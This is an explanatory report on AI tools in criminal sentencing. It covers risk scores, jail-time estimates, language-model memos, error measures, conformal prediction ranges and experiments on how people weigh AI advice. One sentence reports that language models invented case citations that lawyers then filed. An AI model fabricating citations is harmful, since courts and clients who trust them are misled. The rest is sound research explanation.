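# AI advice in sentencing: how people use jail-time estimates and risk scores

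## What a sentencing decision involves and what kinds of advice AI gives

After a defendant pleads guilty or is found guilty, a judge sets the sentence, which may be a fine, supervision in the community, prison or some mixture of these. Judges have long had advice on this decision from probation officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Many now also have computer-generated numbers or text, though they still decide the sentence themselves. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, many courts use scores that estimate how likely a person is to offend again, some defence lawyers present statistical forecasts of the likely sentence, and at least one company offers judges software that summarises case papers.

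### What the judge decides

The legislature sets the maximum sentence for an offence by statute, and sometimes a minimum. In some systems, official guidelines set narrower limits within the statutory ones. A "sentencing range" is the minimum and maximum punishment that the law or a guideline allows.

In the US federal courts, the judge works out an offence level, which reflects the seriousness of the conduct, and a criminal history category, which reflects the defendant's record. The judge then looks up the sentencing range in the table of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal guidelines. At offence level 20, a person in the lowest history category faces 33 to 41 months and a person in the highest faces 70 to 87. The ranges are narrow because Congress capped their width. The Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025) explains that the top may exceed the bottom by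 no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater, so a range that starts at 33 months can go no higher than 41.

The federal sentencing range has been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005. The judge must still calculate the range correctly, but then weighs the whole case against a list of statutory factors and may sentence above or below it. Much of this weighing concerns aggravating facts, which make the offence more serious or the offender more blameworthy, and mitigating facts, which do the opposite. For example, a weapon makes a robbery more serious, while a minor role or real remorse usually counts in the offender's favour.

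Judges rarely learn those facts from a trial. About 97 percent of federal convictions for felonies and the more serious misdemeanours rest on a guilty plea, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, so the main account of the case is a presentence report. A probation officer interviews the defendant, investigates the offence and the defendant's background, and reports the findings with a calculation of the sentencing range. The officer may add a confidential recommendation to the judge. Prosecution and defence can dispute the report. The judge ordinarily accepts a disputed fact if it is more likely than not to be true, and may use hearsay that a trial judge would exclude, provided it is reliable enough. Any error left in the report carries over to tools that take their inputs from it.

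A sentencing decision also depends on what the punishment is for. Under *18 U.S.C. § 3553*, a US federal sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve four purposes: just punishment for the offence (retribution), deterrence of crime, protection of the public from this defendant, and rehabilitation through training or treatment. For adults in England and Wales, section 57 of the *Sentencing Act 2020* lists punishment, the reduction of crime, reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to the people the offence harmed. A 2026 amendment added the words "including victims of crime" to the protection of the public, according to barristers at Drystone Chambers. The list has no order of priority, and the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* acknowledges that the purposes can conflict in a given case. Retribution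 concerns what the person did. A prediction of reoffending can inform only the part of the decision about what the person may do next, which matters for protection and rehabilitation.

### A fictional burglary case

Suppose a 22-year-old man breaks into an empty house one afternoon and takes a laptop and some jewellery. The law in his invented jurisdiction allows 12 to 60 months in prison. He has one earlier conviction, for theft, and he pleads guilty. At the hearing the judge learns that he returned the jewellery and apologised to the owner before the police had identified him. After reading the file and hearing both sides, she settles on 24 months. An AI system trained on past sentences then estimates 36 months.

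Another judge could lawfully have chosen 40 months, partly because judges can prioritise different purposes of sentencing. The man's youth and apology favour a shorter term if the judge focuses on what he deserves, but his youth and earlier theft favour a longer one if the judge puts protection first, because younger offenders tend to reoffend more. Congress created the guideline system in the 1980s after finding that each judge applied "his own notions of the purposes of sentencing" (quoted in U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2018) and that offenders with similar crimes and histories received very different terms. Federal judges must still consider the need to avoid unwarranted disparities of this kind (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, *Sentencing Factors*).

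*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes several other causes of variation. Strict and lenient judges differ over whether they would rather risk jailing a person who would have stayed out of trouble or releasing one who goes on to offend, and this difference is not necessarily a bias. Judges also respond to things that no database records, such as signs of remorse, so two cases that match on paper may differ in court. Some of the variation is noise from fatigue, a defendant's demeanour, or anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later figure towards it even when the number is irrelevant. Judges also simplify their decisions. In an experiment on bail decisions by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule that used only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5 percent of the participants.

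Advice that drew every judge towards the average sentence would shrink all these differences, both those with good reasons behind them and those that are noise. In the burglary case, the 12-month gap between the judge's figure and the estimate may reflect her inconsistency or the returned jewellery, and no one can tell which from the number 36.

### Bail and parole are different decisions

Bail and parole decisions resemble sentencing, and courts and boards use some of the same tools for them. At bail, a court decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. At parole, a board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence in the community. Congress abolished federal parole in 1984, but federal prisoners can still earn up to 54 days off for each year of good behaviour, so a 36-month sentence can shrink by as much as 162 days. Some states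 kept their parole boards, and Pennsylvania's has used a machine-learning forecast of reoffending. Because prisoners may serve less time than the court imposed, anyone reading a jail-time estimate needs to know whether it counts months imposed or months served.

Bail is also a narrower decision than sentencing, so findings from bail hearings carry over only in part. In the bail cases that Kleinberg and colleagues analysed in 2018, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the researchers could compare judges and an algorithm on roughly the same question. A sentencing judge may imprison a person who poses no risk because the offence deserves it. Researchers who score that sentence as a failed prediction misread it, an error that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss as the omitted payoff problem.

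### Four kinds of advice

The software on offer produces four different things, and they differ most in what could prove them wrong.

| Advice | Question | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Will this person reoffend? | Rearrest or reconviction records after release |
| Jail-time estimate | What have courts imposed in such cases? | The sentences that courts actually impose |
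| Recommended sentence | What should the court impose? | No later event; only argument about law and purpose |
| Language model's analysis | What is in the file, and what follows from it? | The documents and the cited law, for the factual parts |

A **risk score** is a number or category that expresses how likely a person is to be rearrested or reconvicted or, at bail, to miss court. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, lists three common instruments at sentencing: COMPAS, the Level of Service Inventory – Revised and its successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. Typical inputs are age, criminal history and employment. "AI" is a loose term for most of these instruments, which are older statistical formulas, some simple enough to add up by hand. The raw output is a probability, and someone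 has to decide where "high risk" begins. Data can't determine whether a 35 percent chance of reoffending belongs in that category, because the answer depends on which errors people are willing to tolerate.

The plainest version of a **jail-time estimate** involves no AI at all. With the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information*, an online platform for federal judges, a user picks a guideline, an offence level and a criminal history category and gets the average and median terms from the last five fiscal years. If fewer than three matching offenders went to prison, the platform gives no figure. Small choices of counting matter here. The default average covers only people who received a prison term; an optional one includes probation as zero months. If five of ten similar offenders got 20 months and five got probation, the first average is 20 and the second is 10, and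 both are correct. The Commission states that the figures are not its recommendation for any case. SentencingStats, a commercial product, applies machine learning to federal sentencing data, and federal defenders have begun to use its reports to argue for shorter terms. (How such a system arrives at a figure, and how wrong the figure may be, is the subject of the next section.)

A **recommended sentence** goes beyond describing what courts do and advises what this court ought to do. The probation officer's confidential recommendation is the human equivalent. Virginia introduced a risk instrument in 2003 that comes with a recommendation to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but the Blavatnik School's survey names no American system that recommends a length of prison term. An estimate can easily become a recommendation by accident, though. If the court's software displays the burglary estimate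 of 36 months under the heading "suggested sentence", the heading implies, without any argument, that past practice was right.

A **language model** is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text in response to text. Learned Hand, a product for judges, writes a memo that summarises the parties' briefs, links to the cited sources and flags places where a lawyer has misrepresented the facts. Prosecutors and defence lawyers use general models to summarise precedents and draft motions, and courts have fined or suspended lawyers for filing case citations that these models invented. A memo written by a language model can combine a fact from the file, an interpretation of the law and a suggested sentence in one paragraph, and the reader has to separate them before checking any of them.

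The use of an AI output also depends on who receives it. Judges and probation staff increasingly see risk scores attached to bail decisions or sentencing recommendations, according to *AI Across the Criminal Justice System* (2026), by the retired judge MacKenzie and the prosecutor David Wallace. A jail-time estimate may matter more to the lawyers, because so many cases end in a plea. A defendant whose lawyer tells him "36 months" may accept an offer of 30 that he would otherwise have refused, and a prosecutor with the same estimate may decline to offer 24. At that point, no judge has reviewed the estimate, and the defendant often has no way to examine the method behind it. Later sections cover the law on that.

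### Trust, reliance and override

The judge's 24 months is her *initial judgement*, the decision or estimate a person makes before seeing the AI advice. Without a record of it, an observer who sees a final sentence of 36 months cannot tell whether she added a year after seeing the advice or had 36 months in mind all along.

*Trust* is what a person believes about the adviser's reliability, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is how far the person's decision moves towards the advice. A person can have one without the other. The judge might rate the system highly but stay at 24 months because she thinks this burglary is unusual, or she might think the system worthless but still drift to 28 because 36 was the last number she saw. Judges' survey answers about whether they trust or ignore a tool are therefore weak evidence of how it affects their sentences.

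*Over-reliance* means following advice that makes the decision worse, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that would have made it better. Both definitions need a standard for what counts as better that does not come from the advice. Experimenters often get one by choosing a task with a known answer, such as whether a past defendant was rearrested, but a sentence has no such answer. If the returned jewellery is a sound reason for leniency, the judge over-relies by moving from 24 months to 36. If it is not, and she had lost track of the usual sentence for burglary, she under-relies by staying at 24. Anyone who evaluates a sentencing tool therefore has to say which standard applies, and people who disagree about punishment will disagree about whether a judge relied on the tool too much or too little.

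An *override* is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. A judge can override Virginia's advice to divert an offender from prison, but not a "high risk" label alone, because the label does not recommend a sentence. An override is not necessarily a mistake, since the judge may have information that the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find high override rates in the field studies and little evidence on when overriding helps.

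### Three questions about any tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people may have in mind when they ask whether a tool works. *Predictive validity* is how close the tool's predictions come to what happens. The *AI-versus-human* question is whether they come closer than an unaided judge's predictions. The *AI-plus-human* question is how, if at all, receiving the tool's prediction as advice changes a judge's decisions.

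In their notation, *Y* is the outcome, such as rearrest. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), a function of the recorded facts *X*. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant facts the tool doesn't receive and *ε* is noise. Predictive validity compares *f*(*X*) with *Y*. The AI-versus-human comparison compares the tool's error, |*Y* − *f*(*X*)|, with the judge's, |*Y* − *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)|. The AI-plus-human comparison is between the decision a judge makes alone and the one she makes with the tool. Those decisions also depend on retribution and deterrence, which are not part of either prediction.

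A tool can be valid and still predict less accurately than the judge. A systematic review of risk instruments used at sentencing, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUC values between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Those instruments predict better than chance, but the figures don't show whether judges do better still. Studies comparing algorithms with judges at bail have had mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated by simulation that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent, while Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, misclassified more defendants than the judges did.

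A tool can also be more accurate than the judge without improving her decisions, because she may ignore it or follow it in just those cases where *U* mattered. A tool that is less accurate overall can still help her if its mistakes fall in different cases from hers and she can tell the two kinds of case apart.

In the burglary case, suppose that the system's estimates fall within six months of the actual sentence in eight burglaries out of ten. That is respectable predictive validity, and it is probably the figure a vendor would quote. Experienced judges guessing their colleagues' sentences might be that close in nine cases out of ten, in which case they would learn little from the system about the going rate. They might also manage only six, and then the system's estimates would be more accurate than theirs. The judge sees the estimate of 36 months and raises her sentence from 24. Whether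 that is an improvement depends on what this man should receive, but the accuracy figures only measure how well the system predicts what other courts gave other people. This man returned the jewellery, and as far as the data show, none of the others had returned what they stole.

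## Producing a jail-time estimate with an error range

The system in the burglary case estimated 36 months after the judge had settled on 24. To produce such a figure, a developer chooses what to predict, extracts the facts from past judgments, and then either looks up similar cases or fits a model that converts facts into months. The developer then tests the system on cases it has not seen and uses the errors to set the error range, a band around an estimate that should contain the actual sentence a stated percentage of the time. Much of the research uses Chinese criminal judgments, which the public website China Judgments Online publishes in bulk. The research covers sentencing, not bail, and tests the software alone, without a judge using it to decide cases.

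### Choosing what to predict

Developers usually predict the sentence a court imposed, in months, so they need rules for converting a judgment into that number. *ChJGBench* (2026), a standard test for software that drafts Chinese judgments, counts three years as 36 months. When a judgment lists separate terms and a combined one, it uses only the combined term. It labels life and death sentences instead of giving them numbers. For a suspended sentence, which the defendant serves only if he breaks its conditions, it records the full prison term and leaves out the probation period.

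The U.S. Sentencing Commission uses different rules on its Judiciary Sentencing Information platform. It records a life sentence as 470 months, which reflects the life expectancy of federal offenders, and caps longer terms at that length. If a court imposed "time served", staff calculate the term from the custody dates, or enter one day when those dates are unclear.

These choices change what an estimate means. Under the Chinese rule, a burglar's three-year suspended sentence counts as 36 months in the data, even though the burglar leaves court free. A system that learns from such data could estimate 36 months for a defendant who will probably never enter prison, and a lawyer who read the figure as time behind bars would give bad advice. For this reason, Choi and Oh (2026) argue in *Governing adjudication with AI* that defining the prediction task is itself a decision with legal consequences.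 They would split the prediction target into guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence. They write about South Korea, where the Supreme Court adopted an AI roadmap in December 2025 that includes improving sentencing among its tasks.

Past sentences are a convenient target because courts have recorded them in huge numbers and nobody disputes what they were. They also have some legal relevance because US federal judges must consider unwarranted disparities, although neither reason makes a past sentence correct. Webinar slides from NACDL (2024), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, list the judges' duty alongside data sets for comparing similar defendants.

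### Extracting the facts

The United States Sentencing Commission already does much of this work for federal cases. It collects the court documents, turns them into datafiles and publishes the datafiles, as Kitchens (2025) explains for researchers in *Commission Collection of Individual Sentencing Data*. Elsewhere, developers often start from the text of judgments. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the facts section of each Chinese judgment as the input and the outcome section as the answer. They dropped duplicates, incomplete documents and cases with more than one defendant.

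A language model can read such text directly, but a regression needs a list of coded facts. In *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) coded 35 factors that adjust sentences in assault cases. Thirteen, including youth, attempt and a minor role, take priority in Chinese sentencing. The other 22 include surrender, confession, compensation, the victim's pardon and earlier convictions.

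Some of these facts may not exist yet when someone needs the estimate. A court writes its judgment after it has resolved the disputes, and its account of the facts may stress whatever supports the sentence. A lawyer with a police file and a client's version of events has much less information, so a model's accuracy on finished judgments probably overstates how accurate it would be for her. The input can also contain part of the answer. The list that Dai and colleagues used includes "probation". If that field records that the court suspended the sentence, the model received information that nobody has before the hearing. A buyer should ask when each input becomes known.

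Extraction errors are easier to catch if the software shows where it found each fact. Lee (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law*, proposes such a design for Korean traffic offences, which mostly end in fines. A language model lists possible aggravating and mitigating factors and attaches the source passage to each. The software marks each factor as unverified and does not use it until a prosecutor has compared it with the passage and approved it.

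### Averages of similar cases

The simplest estimate is the average or median sentence of similar defendants, as on the Sentencing Commission's platform. The calculation is easy to understand, but the result depends on which differences between defendants are ignored. For example, federal law adds at least five years for carrying a gun during a violent crime, and the offence level does not reflect that addition. Without a separate filter, the average for robbery would mix people with and without the extra years. The platform has this filter and excludes the gun cases by default.

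Most of its averages also exclude defendants who received shorter sentences for helping prosecutors. That makes sense for a defendant who has not cooperated, but it removes many low sentences. When the platform appeared in 2021, *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, from the law firm Carlton Fields, complained that it left out almost all the lower sentences and kept all the higher ones. The optional average that includes probation addresses part of that complaint. Rosen's *Federal Sentencing Explorer*, a law firm's free tool, uses the same agency's files for 805,875 defendants sentenced in fiscal years 2014 to 2025. Users can include or exclude cooperators and narrow the search to one district.

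Every extra filter makes the remaining cases more alike and leaves fewer of them. The user also has to know the final offence level, which the judge decides at sentencing. A lawyer who guesses the level wrong during plea talks gets an accurate average, but for cases at a different offence level from the defendant's.

### Regression

A regression uses all the cases at once. It gives each recorded fact a weight and chooses the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to past sentences. Dai and colleagues built theirs to follow the order in which Chinese guidelines tell judges to work. Leaving out the term for random noise, the formula is:

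sentence = limit( [*a* + *bx*₁ + *cx*₂] × (1 + *p*₁*v*₁)(1 + *p*₂*v*₂)… × [1 + *q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂ + … + *e*] )

Here *a* is the starting point in months, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers of seriously and slightly injured victims. The *v* terms are the 13 priority factors, and the *u* terms are the other 22. A small neural network calculates *e*, an adjustment for influences that the law does not list. The "limit" step moves any result outside the statutory range to the nearest end of that range. The range is 6 to 36 months for minor injuries and 36 to 120 months for serious injuries.

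In an example with invented weights, the burglary starts at 40 months, the guilty plea takes off 20 percent and the earlier theft adds 10 percent, so the estimate is 40 × (1 − 0.2 + 0.1) = 36 months. If returning the stolen goods had a weight of minus 10 percent, the estimate would be 32 months. But the model can only learn that weight if the past cases record whether defendants returned stolen goods, and if enough of them did.

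### Language models with retrieval

A language model can read the whole description of a case instead of a list of coded facts. With retrieval, it can also search documents and use what it finds. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, MSR², built on the small open model Qwen3-8B. MSR² reads the facts and lists the sentencing factors. When it lacks legal information, it writes a query and picks a source to search: 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 law books, 200 official sentencing guidelines or 10.7 million criminal judgments. It retrieves the three best matches, continues its analysis and ends with a specific sentence.

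One example shows why the guidelines matter. A man in Hunan province defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan, confessed and compensated the victim. The national statute sets a sentence of three to ten years for fraud involving a "huge" amount but does not define "huge". Hunan's guideline does, and 50,000 yuan qualifies. MSR² found the guideline and predicted three years, the sentence the court had imposed. An older system that relied on statutes and precedents predicted one to two years.

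The researchers trained MSR² by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a reward strengthens the better ones. The final answer determined 80 percent of the reward. The other 20 percent came from a second language model, which rated the list of sentencing factors. On 200 cases, its ratings correlated at 0.59 with the combined ratings of three legal experts, not far below the correlation of 0.64 among the experts themselves.

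The researchers drew 82,138 cases from CAIL2018, a widely used Chinese benchmark, after removing life and death sentences, zero terms, and cases with several charges or several applicable articles of law. They set aside a tenth of the sample, about 8,200 cases, as the test set, and used a separate collection of 1,698 cases, CJO22, only for testing. They sorted sentences into ten bands, such as 6 to 9 months, 9 to 12 months and over ten years, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell into the same band as the imposed sentence.

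| System | Correct band, CAIL2018 (%) | Correct band, CJO22 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies with a linear classifier | 42.05 | 33.16 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, prompted only | 38.05 | 37.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with the same retrieval, no training | 28.16 | 29.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning, no retrieval | 41.84 | 37.63 |
| MSR² | 46.18 | 44.29 |

MSR² scored highest, but it still chose the wrong band more often than the right one. On CAIL2018, it scored four points higher than a 1990s method that looks only at word frequencies. Its lead grew to eleven points on CJO22, where the case descriptions are more than three times as long, so the older method seems to depend more on the style of the cases it learned from. Retrieval did badly without training but helped within the trained system. At one checkpoint on CJO22, accuracy was 38.40 percent with all four sources and 34.22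 percent with statutes alone. The comparison does not include the strongest commercial models of 2026, so it may understate what prompting alone can do.

The second measure, macro-F1, scores each band on how many of its cases the system finds and how often the system is right when it picks that band. It then averages the scores over the ten bands, so a rare band counts as much as a common one. MSR² scored 28.84 percent on CAIL2018 and 28.07 percent on CJO22, so it does much worse on unusual sentence lengths than its accuracy suggests.

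Scoring by band also hides the size of an error. A prediction of 10 months for an 8-month sentence counts as wrong, even though it is closer than a prediction of 11 years for a 15-year sentence, which counts as right. The results table gives no error in months, and readers can't work out an error range from "46 percent in the correct band".

None of this establishes that a language model is the best choice for a new sentencing tool. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) compares models that predict the damages awarded by the European Court of Human Rights. A model built from decision trees, which split cases by their recorded features, missed by 9,881 euros on average. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large language model, missed by 16,400 euros when prompted without examples, and a smaller language model that reasoned step by step missed by 10,782. These results may not carry over to prison terms, but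 a developer would need to test a simple model as well to know whether a more expensive one is worth its cost.

### Measuring the error

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the predicted and imposed sentences, whether the prediction is too high or too low. If a system's predictions for three sentences are off by 4, 6 and 20 months, its mean absolute error is 10 months. The measure is easy to understand, but long sentences dominate it.

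The other common measure is the share of predictions within a set percentage of the imposed sentence. With an imposed sentence of 30 months and a 20 percent tolerance, any prediction from 24 to 36 months counts as correct. Suppose the three imposed sentences above were 10, 30 and 100 months and the predictions were 14, 36 and 80. The last two predictions are within 20 percent. The first is 40 percent off and counts as wrong, although it has the smallest error in months. Before the court imposes a sentence, the same tolerance can be used to work out which sentences would make an estimate correct. An estimate of 36 months would be correct if the court imposed between 30 and 45 months. If the court imposes probation and the data record zero months, only a prediction of exactly zero counts as correct, because any percentage of zero is zero.

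*LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how bad search results affect a language model's jail-time estimates. With the correct documents, the estimates were off by an average of 24.3 months (the mean absolute error). When the researchers added six documents that looked legally plausible but were irrelevant to the case, the error rose to 31.7 months. A vendor's error figure for a retrieval system therefore means little unless the test included the search step.

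Published scores often resemble one of these measures but are calculated differently. Dai and colleagues had 87,588 judgments for minor injuries and 9,228 for serious ones, used a fifth of them for testing, and reported accuracies of 86.66 and 95.25 percent. Each figure is 1 minus the average relative error, not the share of correct predictions. An error counts as zero if the prediction is within 20 percent of the imposed sentence or within two months of it, whichever allows more. For example, if two imposed sentences were both 30 months and the predictions were 36 and 45, the first error would count as zero and the second as 50 percent. The score would be 75 percent, although only half the predictions were within the tolerance.

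The statutory limits also help these scores, since every prediction for a minor injury must fall between 6 and 36 months. A plain neural network with the same limits scored 85.66 and 94.38 percent, so the legal structure added about one point. The structure also makes the model easier to inspect, which may matter more than the higher score. The scores could be a little too high, because the researchers ran the models that start from random values ten times and kept the best run. They describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing that run.

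Kang and colleagues score each prediction as exp(−3 × relative error), which gives 1 for a perfect prediction, about 0.55 for a 20 percent error and 0.22 for a 50 percent error. Their best model averaged 0.551 on 20,396 recent cases. If all its errors were the same size, each would be about 20 percent. But the errors vary, and each additional point of error lowers the score by less than the one before, so the mean relative error is at least about 20 percent. For the median sentence in their data, which is 7 (presumably months), a 20 percent error is about six weeks.

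Sentences seem to be harder to predict than the rest of a judgment. *RLJP* (2025), another Chinese system, was much less accurate on prison terms than on charges and articles of law, and its developers suspect that complex sentencing factors and judges' subjective judgment are responsible. Some error will remain however good the model gets. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) shows mathematically that no predictor can be perfectly accurate if noise affects the sentences. For example, if two burglaries have identical files but one got 24 months and the other 36, any single estimate for both will miss by at least six months on average.

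MacKenzie and Wallace advise courts to ask whether developers tested a tool on representative data and disclosed its error rates. For a jail-time estimate, I would want developers to report the error in months for each offence and compare it with the error of a simple rule, such as "always predict the median sentence for this offence".

### Turning past errors into a range

An average error does not tell the judge how far off this estimate of 36 might be. *Conformal prediction* is a method for converting past errors into a range that contains the outcome with a chosen frequency. It works with any of the three methods, because it only needs their estimates. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) describes it as a wrapper around a prediction algorithm and mentions the length of prison sentences as one thing that people predict in this field. The simplest version has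 four steps:

1. Divide the past cases into two parts and fit the model on one part only.
2. Use the model to estimate the sentence in each held-out case, and note by how many months each estimate was off, ignoring direction.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent target and *n* held-out cases, take the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Subtract that error from each new estimate to get the bottom of the range, and add it to get the top.

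With 19 held-out cases, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 14 months, the estimate of 36 months becomes a range of 22 to 50 months.

Step 3 uses the 18th error because of where the new case's error could rank. The new case and the 19 old ones have 20 errors in total. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than the error from step 3, so the chance of this is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent.

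*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) states the goal as P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*, where *Y* is the outcome, here the imposed sentence, *C*(*X*) is the range for a case with facts *X*, and *α* is the share of misses the developer accepts, here 0.1. This can hold even if the model is wrong, because a poor model makes larger errors and so gets wider ranges. According to *Conformal Prediction for Dose-Response Models with Continuous Treatments* (2024), the guarantee also applies to finite samples and does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

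Nineteen held-out cases are enough to calculate a range, but too few for a product. The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 cases that the developer might have held out. If the cases are independent, about one such set in twelve produces ranges that cover fewer than 80 percent of future sentences. With 999 held-out cases, the ranges will usually cover between 88 and 92 percent. With fewer than nine cases, the method can't produce a 90 percent range, because the position in step 3 is higher than the number of errors. Three held-out cases, the minimum at which the Sentencing Commission's platform shows an average, could support a 75 percent range at best.

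A fixed margin in months also fails for short jail sentences. An estimate of 6 months, plus or minus 14, gives a range of minus 8 to 20 months, but a jail term can't be negative. Cutting the range off at zero fixes this, but "0 to 20 months" is still nearly useless to a defendant who expects about six.

The developer can fix this by dividing each error in step 2 by the estimate, so that a 10-month miss on an estimate of 40 becomes 0.25. The sorting and counting stay the same. If the 18th smallest relative error is 0.4, the margin is 40 percent of each new estimate. The estimate of 36 gets a range of about 22 to 50 months, as before, and the estimate of 6 gets about 4 to 8. This works well if errors grow in proportion to the estimate. Otherwise, the ranges will be too narrow for short sentences and too wide for long ones, or the reverse, so the developer should check coverage separately for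 short and long sentences.

A range can be correct but disappointingly long. In the burglary case, the law allows 12 to 60 months, and a range of 22 to 50 covers more than half of that. A vendor will be tempted to advertise a shorter range. Evaluators usually judge ranges by how often they contain the outcome and by how long they are. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that this pair of measures has inherent limits, and its subtitle warns that shorter intervals are not always better.

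### When the 90 percent does not hold

Everything above assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) relies on the same assumption for predictions about offenders. The assumption often fails in courts, for example when the legislature raises a maximum sentence, a new guideline comes into force, or prosecutors start to charge minor cases that they used to drop. Dai and colleagues reject a closely related assumption, that cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, because they consider it untrue of real judicial data.

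In the damages benchmark *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, the tree-based model had a mean error of 8,143 euros on cases like those in its training data and 10,797 euros on unfamiliar ones, about a third more. A range calibrated on the familiar cases would be too narrow for the unfamiliar ones. The age of the data is also a concern in sentencing. Kang and colleagues collected judgments from 2024 to 2026 because CAIL2018, the benchmark behind MSR², comes from considerably older documents.

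A developer can hold out the most recent cases for testing instead of a random sample, and a court can count how many sentences fall inside their ranges after the system goes live. If only 75 of the last 100 sentences fell inside their 90 percent ranges, the ranges need recalibration. But if judges move towards the estimates they see (the next section describes how people do this), more sentences will fall inside the ranges even if the model has not improved.

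Even if courts' sentencing patterns stay the same, ranges that contain the imposed sentence in 90 percent of all cases can do so much less often for a rare offence. For example, 1,000 cases might consist of 950 burglaries and 50 arsons. If the ranges contain the imposed sentence in 93 percent of the burglaries and 33 percent of the arsons, they are right in about 900 cases, and the vendor's claim of 90 percent is true. But they are wrong in about two-thirds of the arson cases.

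The obvious remedy is to calibrate each offence separately, using its own held-out errors. A 90 percent range for arson, for example, requires at least nine arson cases and preferably hundreds, but rare offences have few cases. Dividing cases into finer groups creates the same problem. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) presents a method that allows predictions for particular types of offender, but the guarantees for them are asymptotic, meaning they hold only in the limit as the number of cases grows. When there are too few cases, the honest options are to give a much wider range or no range.

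### What the range does not mean

The error range of 22 to 50 months is different from the legal range. A 15-month sentence in the burglary case would be lawful even though it falls outside the error range, and another defendant's error range might extend past the statutory maximum. Lee's Korean proposal computes a legal range. A program counts the aggravating and mitigating factors that the prosecutor has approved and applies the guideline's rules, which set a basic fine of 5 to 8 million won for one class of drunk driving. That range is wrong only if someone got a fact or a rule wrong, whereas an error range can miss the sentence in one case out of ten and still be working as intended. The Sentencing Commission keeps the two separate by telling judges who use its platform to look at past sentences only after they have calculated the guideline range.

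The range estimates what sentence a court would impose, which may not be a just one. Nobody has measured the correct sentence for a burglary, so the developer checks predictions against what courts did. If courts have punished burglary too harshly for twenty years, an accurate system will predict harsh sentences, and conformal prediction will put a well-calibrated range around them. An accurate system will also reproduce any unjustified differences between groups of defendants in the old cases, which a later section discusses. Kang and colleagues use the past distribution of sentences for each charge to help judge whether their tool's predictions are plausible, but they warn against reading it as a model of what sentences should be.

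The judge's sentence of 24 months is inside the range of 22 to 50, so it is within the system's usual error and the estimate gives her no reason to think she has lost track of the going rate. If she had chosen 20 months, she would have been outside the range, and it might have been worth asking why, though the returned jewellery could justify the shorter sentence.

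## How people change their jail-time estimates after AI advice

To find out how people use an AI system's estimate, researchers have to record what each person thought before and after seeing it. Patricia Kahr, Gerrit Rooks, Martijn Willemsen and Chris Snijders did this in a series of experiments at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Their participants, who were not judges, estimated jail sentences for criminal cases, saw an AI system's advice and then estimated the sentences again.

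### Weight of advice

Suppose that a participant in such an experiment reads the burglary file and estimates 24 months. The system's estimate is 36, and she changes hers to 30. Her *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that she moved:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (30 − 24) / (36 − 24) = 0.5

The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 24 months and 1 if she had adopted the advised 36. It can also fall below 0 or above 1. If she had moved away from the advice, to 21 months, it would be −0.25, and if she had gone past it, to 39, it would be 1.25.

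The measure is unreliable when the person's initial estimate is close to the system's. If the system's estimate is 36 months and hers is too, the formula divides by zero and her weight of advice is undefined. If she starts at 35 and ends at 37, her weight is 2, the same as for someone who went from 24 to 48. An evaluator should decide how to treat such cases before looking at the data, for instance by excluding those where the two initial estimates are less than three months apart, and should report how many cases were excluded.

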